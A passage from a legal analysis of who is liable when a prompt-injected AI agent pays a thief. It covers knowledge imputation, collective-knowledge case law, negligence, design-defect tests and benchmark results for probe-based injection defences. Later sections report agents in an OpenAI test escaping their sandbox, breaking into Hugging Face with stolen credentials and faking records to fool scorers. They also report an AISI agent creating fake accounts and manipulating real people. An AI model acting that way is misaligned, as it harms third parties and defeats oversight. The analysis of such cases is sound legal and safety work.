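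The exception might still fail against the firm's own client, because it does not apply when an outsider reasonably relied on the legal agent's authority. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), which DeMott discusses, a firm's representative tricked a client into transferring her investments to him. The House of Lords held the firm liable, although the firm knew nothing of the fraud and gained nothing from it. The bookkeeping client could similarly argue that it trusted the firm and had no way of judging the firm's software. If that argument succeeded, the client might not need to prove that the firm knew anything.

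The developer might also use imputation as a defense. When a company sues its auditor for missing a fraud by the company's own officers, DeMott notes, the auditor can reply that the officers' knowledge was the company's, so nobody misled the company. If the bookkeeping firm sued the developer for supplying a model that follows strangers' instructions, the developer could likewise reply that the firm's agent knew about the attack. The developer would then escape liability because of a signal inside its own product that its customer could not read.

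### *United States v. Bank of New England*

Imputation is simplest when one person knows everything that matters, but large companies divide their work, and often no single employee knows it all. The leading American case on adding employees' knowledge together is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987).

James McDonough was a regular customer at one of the bank's branches. Federal law required the bank to file a report within 15 days whenever a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, McDonough handed a single teller between two and four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in one bundle. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until May 1985, after it had received a grand jury subpoena. At trial, McDonough and two head tellers were acquitted, and the bank was convicted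 of 31 felonies.

The prosecution had to prove that the bank acted wilfully, meaning that it knew of the reporting duty and intended to disobey it. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the judge said, "the bank knows them all".

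She dealt with intent separately. The jury could find that the bank had acted wilfully if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its obligations. To decide this, the jury could consider what the bank had done to inform its staff of the law, check that they complied and respond to warnings.

The bank objected that a jury could convict it on this basis for negligently running a poor communications network. The First Circuit upheld the convictions. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge among employees as they divide work, and that a company cannot claim innocence on the ground that no single employee understood the full significance of what several of them knew. The court thought the instruction "not only proper but necessary" given how the bank was organised.

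But the evidence against individual employees was strong. A former teller testified that she had known the withdrawals were reportable because a head teller had told her, and that the head teller had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Bank employees speculated that he was a bookie and suspected he was arranging his withdrawals to avoid the reports. A memo to branch managers and head tellers required them to report multiple transactions that together exceeded $10,000 in a day. In August 1984, while there was still time to report the latest withdrawal, investigators told the branch that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable, but the bank did nothing.

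Each teller who served McDonough saw the whole withdrawal, and the judge allowed the jury to add up only what employees knew about the reporting rule. The jury therefore didn't have to combine several innocent states of mind into a guilty one. To find intent, it still needed proof that an employee had acted wilfully or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent.

### Courts that refuse to add up innocent knowledge

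In 2010, the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar jury instruction in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* The company had contracted to give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission conflict-free advice about recycling radioactive materials, but it also worked for businesses with an interest in the subject. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for government money. The trial judge told the jury to combine the employees' knowledge into "one collective pool of information", and the jury awarded almost $2 million in damages, which the Act triples.

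The D.C. Circuit overturned the False Claims Act verdict. The jury instruction allowed a finding that the company knowingly made false claims even if no employee knew about both the government contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The court objected to proving knowledge by piecing together "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge", a phrase it quoted from another court.

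The court distinguished the *Bank of New England* case partly because the proof of intent there had depended on particular employees. The False Claims Act also addresses companies that compartmentalize information, since its definition of "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. If a company's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, the government can use that structure to prove either one. It must still prove more than a failure of communication.

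*Speech Without Speakers* (Ligansky, 2024) describes a split among the federal appeals courts over a related question in securities fraud. Investors in these cases must allege facts that strongly suggest an intent to deceive or recklessness before they can demand a company's internal documents. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits require them to identify a person with that state of mind. In *Southland* (2004), the Fifth Circuit refused to combine one employee's statement with another's knowledge. In *Omnicare* (2014), the Sixth Circuit took a broader view of whose state of mind counts, including senior managers who knowingly tolerate a false statement after others have made it.

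The Second, Seventh and Ninth Circuits sometimes allow a fraud case to proceed before investors have identified an individual who had fraudulent intent. In the Seventh Circuit's *Tellabs* decision (2008), Judge Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. He reasoned that the officials who approved the announcement would have known it was false, even if investors couldn't yet name them. But he thought the company would lack fraudulent intent if a clerk accidentally overstated its earnings and managers passed the figure on in good faith, even if carelessly.

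So even the courts more favourable to investors infer that some person knew. Arnold & Porter's *Whose Mind Is It Anyway* (2010) reported that no federal appeals court had upheld corporate liability on a broad theory of collective intent. The bookkeeping client's difficulty differs from the investors' because no human at either company knew about the fraud, so the client has nobody to identify.

Some scholars think that even the *Bank of New England* decision doesn't support a broad theory of collective knowledge. Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, discusses a 1997 article in which Hagemann and Grinstein argue that courts have used collective knowledge only where the company was wilfully blind. Elliott sees a contradiction in this, because a company that is a single mind with all its employees' knowledge can't also be avoiding that knowledge. But managers can avoid learning what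 their tellers know, so the contradiction arises only when no particular person did the avoiding. In those cases, Hagemann and Grinstein's reading would acquit the company.

### An activation that nobody has read

In the bookkeeping case, the model encodes a warning, the payment tool sends the money, and no human knows about either. A prosecutor might compare the model and the tool to two departments that failed to share information, and ask the jury to combine their knowledge.

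The instruction in the bank's case added up what employees knew. No employee of either company knew what the activations contained, so their combined knowledge did not include the warning. To include it, a court would have to treat the agent as an employee, which the Restatement's position rules out, or treat the activations as a company record.

A company can sometimes have notice of a letter it filed without reading. But anyone at the company could open the letter and understand it, whereas nobody can read an activation without a tool such as a probe. A stored activation is more like a blood sample in a hospital freezer, which may contain proof of an infection although the hospital does not know the diagnosis until someone runs the test. Companies rarely store activations, so in most cases there would be nothing to test.

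If the firm rents a closed model, the activations arise on the developer's computers, not the firm's. The First Circuit combined the knowledge of employees within one bank, but its reasoning does not extend to combining a signal on one company's computers with a payment made by another company.

Elliott offers a version of the doctrine that doesn't require anyone to have known. He borrows from management cybernetics, the study of how organisations regulate themselves, and distinguishes a company's operations from the rules that control them. Such rules have to discard most of the available information, as a thermostat does when it reduces every temperature to "too hot" or "too cold". In his view, the company is at fault if its rules discard information it needs to comply with the law. He sees a collective knowledge instruction as a way of showing that the company had the information and built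 an inadequate system for using it.

The bank is an awkward example because its staff's failure to follow its rules seems to have been a bigger problem than the rules. According to the court's opinion, McDonough used one teller each time, and the bank's written instructions told staff to combine multiple transactions. Elliott instead says that McDonough split his transactions between tellers and that the bank's rules failed to catch this.

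Elliott's argument fits the bookkeeping firm better, mainly because of information other than the activations. The firm already had the supplier's old account number and presumably a telephone number, but its system allowed an unverified email to override them. To argue the same about the activations, a prosecutor would have to show that the firm could have used them. For a general crime such as fraud, Elliott would look at what other companies in the industry do, how often similar crimes got through and how easily the company could have improved its system. A small firm renting a closed model could do little about the signal, while a developer that already runs injection probes on some of its products could do much more.

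But those questions are about how well a company designed its system, which is normally a matter for negligence law. If the answers decided whether the company knew, it could commit a serious crime by designing a system badly, which was the bank's complaint in 1987.

### Measuring what a company could find out

*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) proposes measuring a company's knowledge by how quickly and reliably it can establish a fact. The idea comes from philosophers who argue that a person's mind can include a notebook or a phone. On this view, a company's mind includes its databases and AI systems.

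Suppose a company has a procedure for checking whether some statement is true. The procedure takes an average time T, and its total error rate is ε. Perrier gives it a score:

s = (1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ)

Here τ is a reference time that depends on the context. A fast and accurate procedure scores close to 1, and a procedure that takes exactly the reference time scores half of what an instant one would. The total error combines the chances of finding the wrong material, misrepresenting it and checking it incorrectly:

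ε = 1 − (1 − ε_retrieval)(1 − ε_generation)(1 − ε_verification)

The company's score for a statement is the highest score among the procedures available to it. The company counts as knowing the statement if this score reaches a threshold, which would depend on the legal standard and the stakes.

In Perrier's account, a company has actual knowledge only if it ran a good procedure, and constructive knowledge if it could have run one but didn't. Deliberately refusing to run a cheap and accurate check is evidence of wilful blindness, and relying on a procedure the company knows to be unreliable is reckless. Unread activations therefore could not give either company actual knowledge, but they might give the developer constructive knowledge if it had a working probe it could have applied. The bookkeeping firm had no such procedure because it had no access to the activations.

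The method has problems even in simple cases. Perrier tested it in a small simulation with 62 documents, in which a company had to score 0.7 to count as knowing a fact. In one task, a company using keyword search found the right answer in 5.9 seconds but scored 0.63, so it did not count as knowing that answer. A company using AI search found the same answer in 2.06 seconds and scored 0.83.

A more serious problem is that a probe can score well even when most of its flags are wrong. Kale and Vishwanath's better probe flagged 74,000 of every million tool outputs when 10,000 of the million contained attacks. Even if every flag had been a false alarm and the probe had missed every attack, it would have been wrong about only 84,000 outputs, so its error rate is at most 8.4%. If it runs in a tenth of a second and the reference time is ten seconds, roughly what the simulation's scores imply, it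 scores at least 0.90. The developer would count as able to know whether an email contained an attack, although at least six out of seven flags would be wrong. A rule that instantly declared every email safe would score higher, at 0.99.

Perrier requires companies to validate a procedure under realistic conditions, which would expose some of this. A court could also use the error rate among flagged emails, which would lower the score to 0.14 or less. But the formula does not specify which error rate to use, and the choice can determine whether the company "knew".

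The choice of reference time matters just as much. Suppose the firm could have checked the new bank details with a ten-minute phone call to the supplier, which would have been right 98% of the time. The call scores 0.02 with a reference time of ten seconds and 0.84 with a reference time of an hour, which seems more sensible for a $200,000 payment. By the second score, the firm had a good way to discover the fraud without using the model.

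### What each kind of awareness could prove

A prosecutor would struggle to charge either company with the theft itself. Federal wire fraud, for example, requires an intent to defraud, and neither company meant to help the stranger. A company is also normally guilty of a federal crime only if someone committed it while acting for the company and at least partly for its benefit. But if the charge required only that the company knew the payment was fraudulent, the value of the internal evidence would depend on what people had done with it.

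A signal that nobody monitored proves almost nothing about what either company knew. It could become relevant if the prosecutor had separate evidence of deliberate avoidance, such as a manager's message telling staff to switch off monitoring so that attacks would not be recorded. Even then, the manager may have expected some attacks without believing that this particular email was very probably fraudulent, and wilful blindness requires that belief.

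An alert is different because people can read it. If an employee saw the alert and released the payment anyway, the company would be treated as knowing about the alert, but not necessarily about the fraud. If only one alert in seven is right, reading one doesn't make her aware of a high probability of an attack. But a one-in-seven chance of sending $200,000 to a thief may well be a substantial risk, and she could have phoned the supplier in a few minutes. So the alert would be better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge, unless the monitor was much more accurate or she had also noticed something else, such as a misspelt address.

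If nobody opened the alert, the prosecutor would have to rely on the company's general behaviour. For crimes where flagrant indifference is enough, hundreds of ignored alerts could suggest it, much as the bank's failure to respond to warnings did.

Whose monitor it was also matters. If the developer's staff saw the alert and told nobody, their knowledge belongs to the developer, and imputation does not pass it to a customer. The position is different if the developer sent a warning to an address that the firm had designated for such warnings. DeMott notes that the law treats formal notifications differently from other knowledge. A notification to someone authorised to receive it is effective even if that person never passes it on. In a civil case, the firm could therefore have notice of the attack even if only the AI agent opened that mailbox. A criminal charge requiring actual knowledge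 would still need a human who had read the warning.

A developer learns of a general risk from research such as Dong and colleagues'. Its scientists may know that the model's activations can reveal planted instructions and that some attacks succeed anyway. Its sales staff may know that bookkeepers use the model to make payments, and its engineers may know that nobody is monitoring the signal. Under the instruction in the bank's case, a jury could combine these facts and find that the developer knew its customers faced a risk that it might have reduced. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would require more, such as evidence that managers had deliberately kept the research from the product team. On either approach, the developer knew about the risk but not about the stranger's email, so the research would support a charge of recklessness at most. It would prove even less against the firm, which could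 have read the research but not the activations.

The research would be more damaging if the developer had publicly contradicted it, for example by telling customers that its model never follows planted instructions when its own tests showed that it sometimes does. The crime would then be the false statement, and the prosecutor would have to show that the people responsible for it knew it was false. The civil securities cases suggest how courts might differ about who those people are. In the Fifth Circuit, a scientist's knowledge would count only if the scientist had helped produce or approve the statement. In the Sixth, a research director's knowledge might count if the director saw the statement and let it stand. A list of who received the test results would help this prosecutor more than any recording of the model's activations.

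## Negligence and defective design

To prove negligence, the client has to show that a reasonable company in the firm's or the developer's position would have foreseen this kind of theft and taken a precaution that the defendant didn't. The client doesn't have to show that anyone knew about the stranger's email. An activation that nobody read until after the loss can still help the client's case, because a company that could have read it in time might have stopped the payment.

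### What the client has to prove

The client must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, that the defendant fell short of reasonable care, and that this caused a loss the law compensates.

The bookkeeping firm clearly owed a duty, since it had agreed to look after the client's money. The developer's duty is much less certain, because the developer has no contract with the client and the client has lost only money. American courts readily hold people responsible for carelessly injuring strangers or damaging their property, but they are reluctant to do so for purely financial losses, partly because a single mistake can cause such losses to many people. The exceptions vary from state to state. If the same planted instruction had made an agent open a valve and flood a warehouse, the developer would find it much harder to deny a duty.

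Foreseeability is easier to show. The client must prove only that theft of this general kind was foreseeable, not that either company expected this particular email. The stranger's crime does not automatically excuse the companies, since a company can be negligent for leaving an opening that a criminal is likely to use. By 2026, government agencies and security firms had published many warnings about prompt injection, and anyone connecting an open mailbox to a payment tool had good reason to read them.

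That leaves breach, the failure to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand put the test into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while nobody was aboard to look after it. A party is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of that loss, or more exactly the amount by which the precaution would reduce it. Courts rarely have real numbers to put into this formula, but it shows which facts matter. The agent's state of mind isn't one of them.

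### What the firm could have done

Suppose the firm changes 100 suppliers' bank details a year, and an employee paid $40 an hour needs ten minutes to confirm each change by calling the number on file. The calls cost about $670 a year. They are worth making if they reduce the yearly chance of losing $200,000 by more than about a third of a percentage point, and a jury could easily find that they would reduce it by more than that.

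The firm could also have let the agent draft changes to supplier records but not save them, or required a person to approve the first payment to any new account. These controls work regardless of how the model handles the email. Some developers offer similar controls. OpenAI, for example, recommends that customers of its coding agent, Codex, use a mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm. If a developer had recommended such a control for payments and the firm had switched it off, the recommendation would be strong evidence against the firm.

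The firm is also responsible for monitoring, at least for what it can see. Lowenstein advises deployers to check whether each agent's credentials are tied to a particular system, purpose and owner. The firm's payment records could have triggered an alert when a large sum went to an account only days old.

The exposure signal adds nothing to this case against the firm, but it might matter for a much larger business. An online marketplace that changes payment details for 100,000 sellers a year would spend about $670,000 on the same calls, and could reasonably say that it cannot phone everyone. A signal that helped it choose whom to phone could then plausibly be the missing precaution. The marketplace might not even need access to its own model's activations, since one of the probes Dong and colleagues trained also worked on other models' transcripts.

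### Whether a model is a product

The client might also claim that the developer's model was a defective product. Product liability developed around physical goods. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998, defines a product as tangible personal property and includes other things if their distribution and use are sufficiently similar. Courts have long excluded services and ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a book on wild mushrooms after readers ate a poisonous one.

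Software has features of both products and services. A developer can sell identical copies to millions of people, as a manufacturer does, but a hosted model also resembles a service that the developer performs and keeps changing. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, to the extent that they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. The bookkeeping client could meet that condition more easily than someone harmed by what a chatbot wrote, because a payment to a thief is an action.

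Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, pleading negligence and strict liability among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that the state calls ChatGPT a defective product and accuses the company of releasing it while knowing that it harmed users. The negligence claim gives the state a route to liability that does not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

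Even if a court treats the model as a product, the Restatement's product rules would probably not cover the bookkeeping client's missing $200,000, because they apply to harm to people and property, not to purely economic loss. The client would do better to argue that the developer designed the model negligently. The duty problem would remain, but the court would judge the design by much the same test as under the product rules.

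### A reasonable alternative design

Under section 2(b) of that Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Courts apply a risk-utility test, which compares the two designs on the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of the change, its effect on the product's usefulness, and the warnings that came with the product. This part of product liability closely resembles negligence because it depends on foreseeable risks and reasonable alternatives, even though people often describe product liability as strict.

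Not every state follows it. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiff can also win by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This second route would help someone suing a developer that holds all the test results.

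A developer's warning to its customers about prompt injection counts in its favour. But according to the Restatement's commentary, a warning that leaves a significant risk is no substitute for a safer design that the seller could reasonably have adopted.

Developers can use the exposure signal to build such a design. Dong and colleagues built a defence in which the probe scores the activations just before each of the agent's turns. When the score exceeds 0.5, the system inserts a short warning about injections at the start of the agent's reasoning, and again in each of the next three turns. They tested the defence on six open models that were comparatively easy to attack, using the eight hardest combinations of attack and instructions in simulated banking and travel tasks. They compared it with simpler defences, including a warning in the agent's standing instructions and a reminder attached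 to every tool result.

The table gives results for two of the models. "Clean tasks" are ordinary tasks with no attack, so a lower figure on them means a less useful agent.

| Defence | Qwen3.5-27B, attacks that succeeded | Qwen3.5-27B, clean tasks completed | Qwen3-8B, attacks that succeeded | Qwen3-8B, clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 92.4% | 47.2% | 65.6% |
| Warning in standing instructions | 3.4% | 92.4% | 38.8% | 72.2% |
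| Reminder on every tool result | 0.1% | 89.0% | 18.2% | 68.0% |
| Warning in reasoning at every turn | 0.0% | 82.4% | 3.6% | 54.3% |
| Warning in reasoning when the probe fires | 0.0% | 89.7% | 2.9% | 69.1% |

On Qwen3.5-27B, the client could prove the case without mentioning activations. The reminder stopped all but about three of 3,408 attacks. The agent completed 261 of 291 clean tasks with the probe-triggered warning and 259 with the reminder, a difference that could easily be chance. Even the warning in the standing instructions cut successful attacks by nine-tenths, with no measurable loss of usefulness. A developer or deployer that omitted all of these would have trouble explaining why. Calling an expert on hidden states would only give the defence something to dispute.

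On Qwen3-8B, by contrast, almost one attack in five still succeeded with the reminder, compared with about one in 34 with the probe-triggered warning. If each attack aimed at $200,000, the average loss per attack would be $36,400 with the reminder and $5,800 with the probe. The probe would therefore save a further $30,600 per attack, compared with about $200 on Qwen3.5-27B. A small number of attacks on the weaker model could justify the cost of building the probe.

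### What the signal adds to the client's case

The last two rows of the table show what the probe and the warning each contribute. On Qwen3-8B, the warning protected the agent about as well when the system inserted it at every turn, without using the probe, but the agent then completed only 54.3% of clean tasks instead of 69.1%. The warning therefore provides most of the protection against attacks, and the probe lets the system omit it when it isn't needed.

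A developer's best answer to a proposed safeguard is often that it would ruin the product. The developer of Qwen3-8B could fairly say that showing the warning at every turn would give customers a noticeably worse agent. The probe largely removes that objection because the warning no longer has to appear at every turn. Internal evidence therefore helps the client most when ordinary safeguards leave a substantial risk and applying the stronger safeguard all the time would make the agent too much worse.

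The probe's false alarms also do less harm here than when an expert offers a reading as proof. If the probe fires on an email from a genuine supplier, the agent only has to reason about injections before it continues. A court could reasonably exclude a probe reading as evidence of what the agent knew and still hear evidence that the developer should have used the probe.

The developer would have several good replies. The percentages come from the hardest attacks in one benchmark, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary email would succeed, and a real attacker could write new text to defeat the warning. The clean tasks may also contain fewer harmless instructions than a real bookkeeper's mailbox, so the loss of usefulness could be greater there. The bookkeeping firm could also have chosen a model that was harder to attack. That would shift some of the blame to the firm, but would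 not explain why the developer left out an easy improvement.

Timing could decide the claim, because the client must show that the alternative was feasible when the developer supplied the model, and Dong and colleagues published only in 2026. But they cite work from 2025 that detected injected tasks from changes in activations, and their own probe for Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.909 with only 256 training examples, so training one requires little data. Unlike a car maker, which loses control of each car when it sells it, a developer that hosts its model can add a safeguard at any time, so a court might expect it to keep up with new research.

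The fact that other developers don't use such probes would not be a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, although tugboats did not generally carry them. The argument from custom is even weaker for injection probes, because Anthropic already runs them in many of its products.

### When reasonable care leaves some risk

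None of these defences stops every attack. On GPT-oss-20B, 7.0% of attacks succeeded even with the probe-triggered warning. If a developer and a deployer take every reasonable precaution and an attack still succeeds, neither is negligent, and the client bears the loss unless someone finds the attacker. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk agents pose to third parties.

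One alternative is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. It covers activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes care and that are not in common use. An agent that pays invoices fits poorly because its dangers are mostly financial and businesses increasingly use such agents. An agent that can attack other companies' computers fits better.

Negligence can also cover more than Hawthorne's question suggests. If no available model can reliably tell a supplier's email from a thief's, reasonable care may require the firm not to let a model make that decision alone. The firm can keep the agent but require a person to approve new bank details. The gap is more serious where adding such a check would remove most of the benefit of automation.

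### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Unlike in the bookkeeping case, no outsider had planted an instruction (a prompt injection), and the evidence of what the agents recognised is their written reasoning rather than their activations. But that evidence is an unusually detailed record of agents stating that an action was outside their authority and then taking it.

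OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through a specified weakness. To measure the models' full abilities, the company had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. It intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They turned a server that supplied software packages into a message board, reached the internet through it and found working passwords for Hugging Face accounts. According to OpenAI, they eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

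Two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Most seem to have hoped to learn how the test was scored. The agents often wrote that their actions were not part of the task. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

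Such statements rarely stopped the agents. METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. One agent gained the power to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it, but kept exploring with credentials it had no right to use. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset, asked the other agents for consent, and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

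These findings have limits. The transcripts were too long for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. The check on whether agents understood that their behaviour was unintended covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. It supports the claim that agents often wrote about going out of scope, but it doesn't give a reliable rate.

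*What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that saying the agents knew they had no permission but cared more about succeeding may describe their behaviour without explaining it. The post reports that some convincing explanations of a small arithmetic model failed on new problems, and adds that a company can soundly refuse to accept a dangerous behaviour before anyone understands its cause. Negligence law requires that kind of judgment, and by July OpenAI had seen a good deal of behaviour on which to base it.

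### Warnings that people could read

According to OpenAI's own account, around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after the package server failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the server, closed the routes they knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice or act on several warning signs.

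OpenAI says that the significance of the agents' communication was not apparent at the time to its incident-response leaders. In a criminal case, it could matter a great deal that these leaders lacked information the on-call staff had. In a negligence case, a plaintiff could argue that a reasonable company would have required those staff to report it. OpenAI could reply that the July escape used a previously unknown vulnerability. But the plaintiff would only have to show that another escape was foreseeable, and agents that had just taken over one server might well find a second way out.

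Ordinary precautions were available here too. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Courts generally do not let a plaintiff use later improvements to prove earlier negligence, though they may admit them to show that a precaution was feasible. A plaintiff might not need that evidence, because OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of its internal coding agents. The purpose of the test explains why the company switched off safeguards that would have blocked the models from attempting the tasks, but not why it ran the test without a monitor, which could have watched the agents without affecting their scores.

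In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI also found that the instructions and software surrounding its commercial coding agent could reduce the tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the original level. A plaintiff could use this result, like the one from the reminder on Qwen3.5-27B, to build a strong argument about precautions without looking inside the model.

### What the lawsuits allege

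A public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California state court in late September 2026. The suit alleges that the company broke California law by failing to control hundreds of agents that it knew were "running amok" without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The alleged knowledge is OpenAI's and concerns what the agents were already doing. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

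California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that the public shares. The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, and any profits from the alleged violations.

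The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology without "the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further accusation that the company obstructed the investigation by withholding details of the incidents it knew about.

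The complaint alleges that the models fail to follow instructions, cheat, attack third parties, and "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state has not yet proved any of these allegations. According to Boone, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since.

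The complaint uses words like "deceive" about the models, but the state doesn't need to prove what any agent knew. It can present the models' behaviour as evidence of how dangerous they were, then try to show that people at OpenAI knew of the danger. Such knowledge mattered in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), where a California appeals court upheld public nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous.

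The agents' written reasoning could help either side on the allegation of deception. METR found that at least 96 agents had faked parts of the record of their actions, mostly in small experiments, and that agents frequently planned how to get past automated security checks. But it found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. Most of the tampering was meant to fool an automated scorer that the agents wrongly believed would read their transcripts. OpenAI could use this to dispute a claim that its models were deceiving its staff. The state could answer that an agent willing to falsify its records is dangerous no matter whom it means to fool, and that a reasonable company would keep records the agent cannot reach.

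### An agent that may not have known people were real

An agent tested by Britain's AI Security Institute deceived people more directly. For a cybersecurity test in July 2026, the institute deliberately gave the agent internet access and switched off the model provider's filters. Lowenstein recounts that the agent researched a volunteer who maintained an open-source project, created fake accounts to make its proposals look popular, and messaged real people to get them or their AI assistants to run malicious code.

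The institute said it could not yet determine when, if ever, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and systems. Lowenstein suggests the answer may affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, but would not by itself settle any legal question of intent.

Negligence depends more on what the testers should have expected from a capable agent with open internet access and reduced safeguards than on what the agent knew. If the agent took everyone it met for part of a simulation, that would not excuse the testers, because a reasonable tester would have considered that possibility. The agent's beliefs could still affect which precaution would have worked. If it thought it was in a simulation, instructions saying that the people were real might have stopped it, but if it already knew they were real, the testers would have needed a control outside the model, such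 as a list of permitted sites. Testers who cannot tell what their agent believes should use the outside control. In this case, a general security monitor flagged unusual network traffic three days after the activity began, and the institute contained the agent within about an hour.

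## Causation and the division of loss

Even if both companies were careless, the client still has to show that this carelessness caused the loss of the $200,000, and a court has to decide how much each company should pay. Both companies will say that the stranger caused the loss. If a recording suggests that the agent recognised the fraud and paid anyway, the developer may add that the agent caused it too.

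### The attacker's crime

Suppose the stranger had used a human clerk to make the payment. If he had bribed her, she would be a thief and he would be her accomplice, but if he had tricked her, she would have committed no crime and the law would treat her act as his. Section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Accomplice Liability*, makes a person answerable for what he causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do, if he has the state of mind the crime requires. Federal law has a similar rule in 18 U.S.C. § 2(b). Mukherjee and Chang call an AI system the "quintessential innocent agent" because it can carry out the act but cannot have a guilty mind in law.

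The stranger's lawyer might reply that this agent was not innocent, since its activations showed suspicion. That reply would achieve little if the agent were a human clerk, because a clerk who knew about the fraud would also be guilty, and the stranger would be guilty as her accomplice. But when the agent is an AI, no other person has committed the theft, so the stranger cannot be anyone's accomplice. If the argument succeeded, nobody would be guilty of a crime that he planned and profited from.

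The word "irresponsible" prevents this because it covers intermediaries such as a young child, who may understand that the money belongs to someone else but whom the law does not hold responsible. An agent that recognised the fraud would be in much the same position. Hawaii has adopted the rule, and according to the commentary in Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Liability for conduct of another*, the rule combines the defendant's state of mind with the conduct he caused. The agent's state of mind is not part of that combination.

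Software is not a "person" either, so the Code's wording fits imperfectly. *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code*, a section of a criminal law treatise, describes the principle as covering anyone who uses an "innocent instrumentality", a term that fits software better. A court that took "person" literally could still treat the agent as the stranger's tool and the payment as the stranger's own act.

The stranger might also argue that the agent's decision broke the causal chain. Criminal law sometimes excuses a defendant when another human makes a free and informed choice to cause the harm. But another part of the treatise, *§ 14.03 Proximate Cause (or "Legal Cause")*, explains that the law also distinguishes coincidences from responses to what the defendant did. The payment was a response to the stranger's email, and the one he wanted. A prosecutor also doesn't have to show that the email fooled the agent.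 In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the federal fraud statutes do not require proof that a victim relied on the lie.

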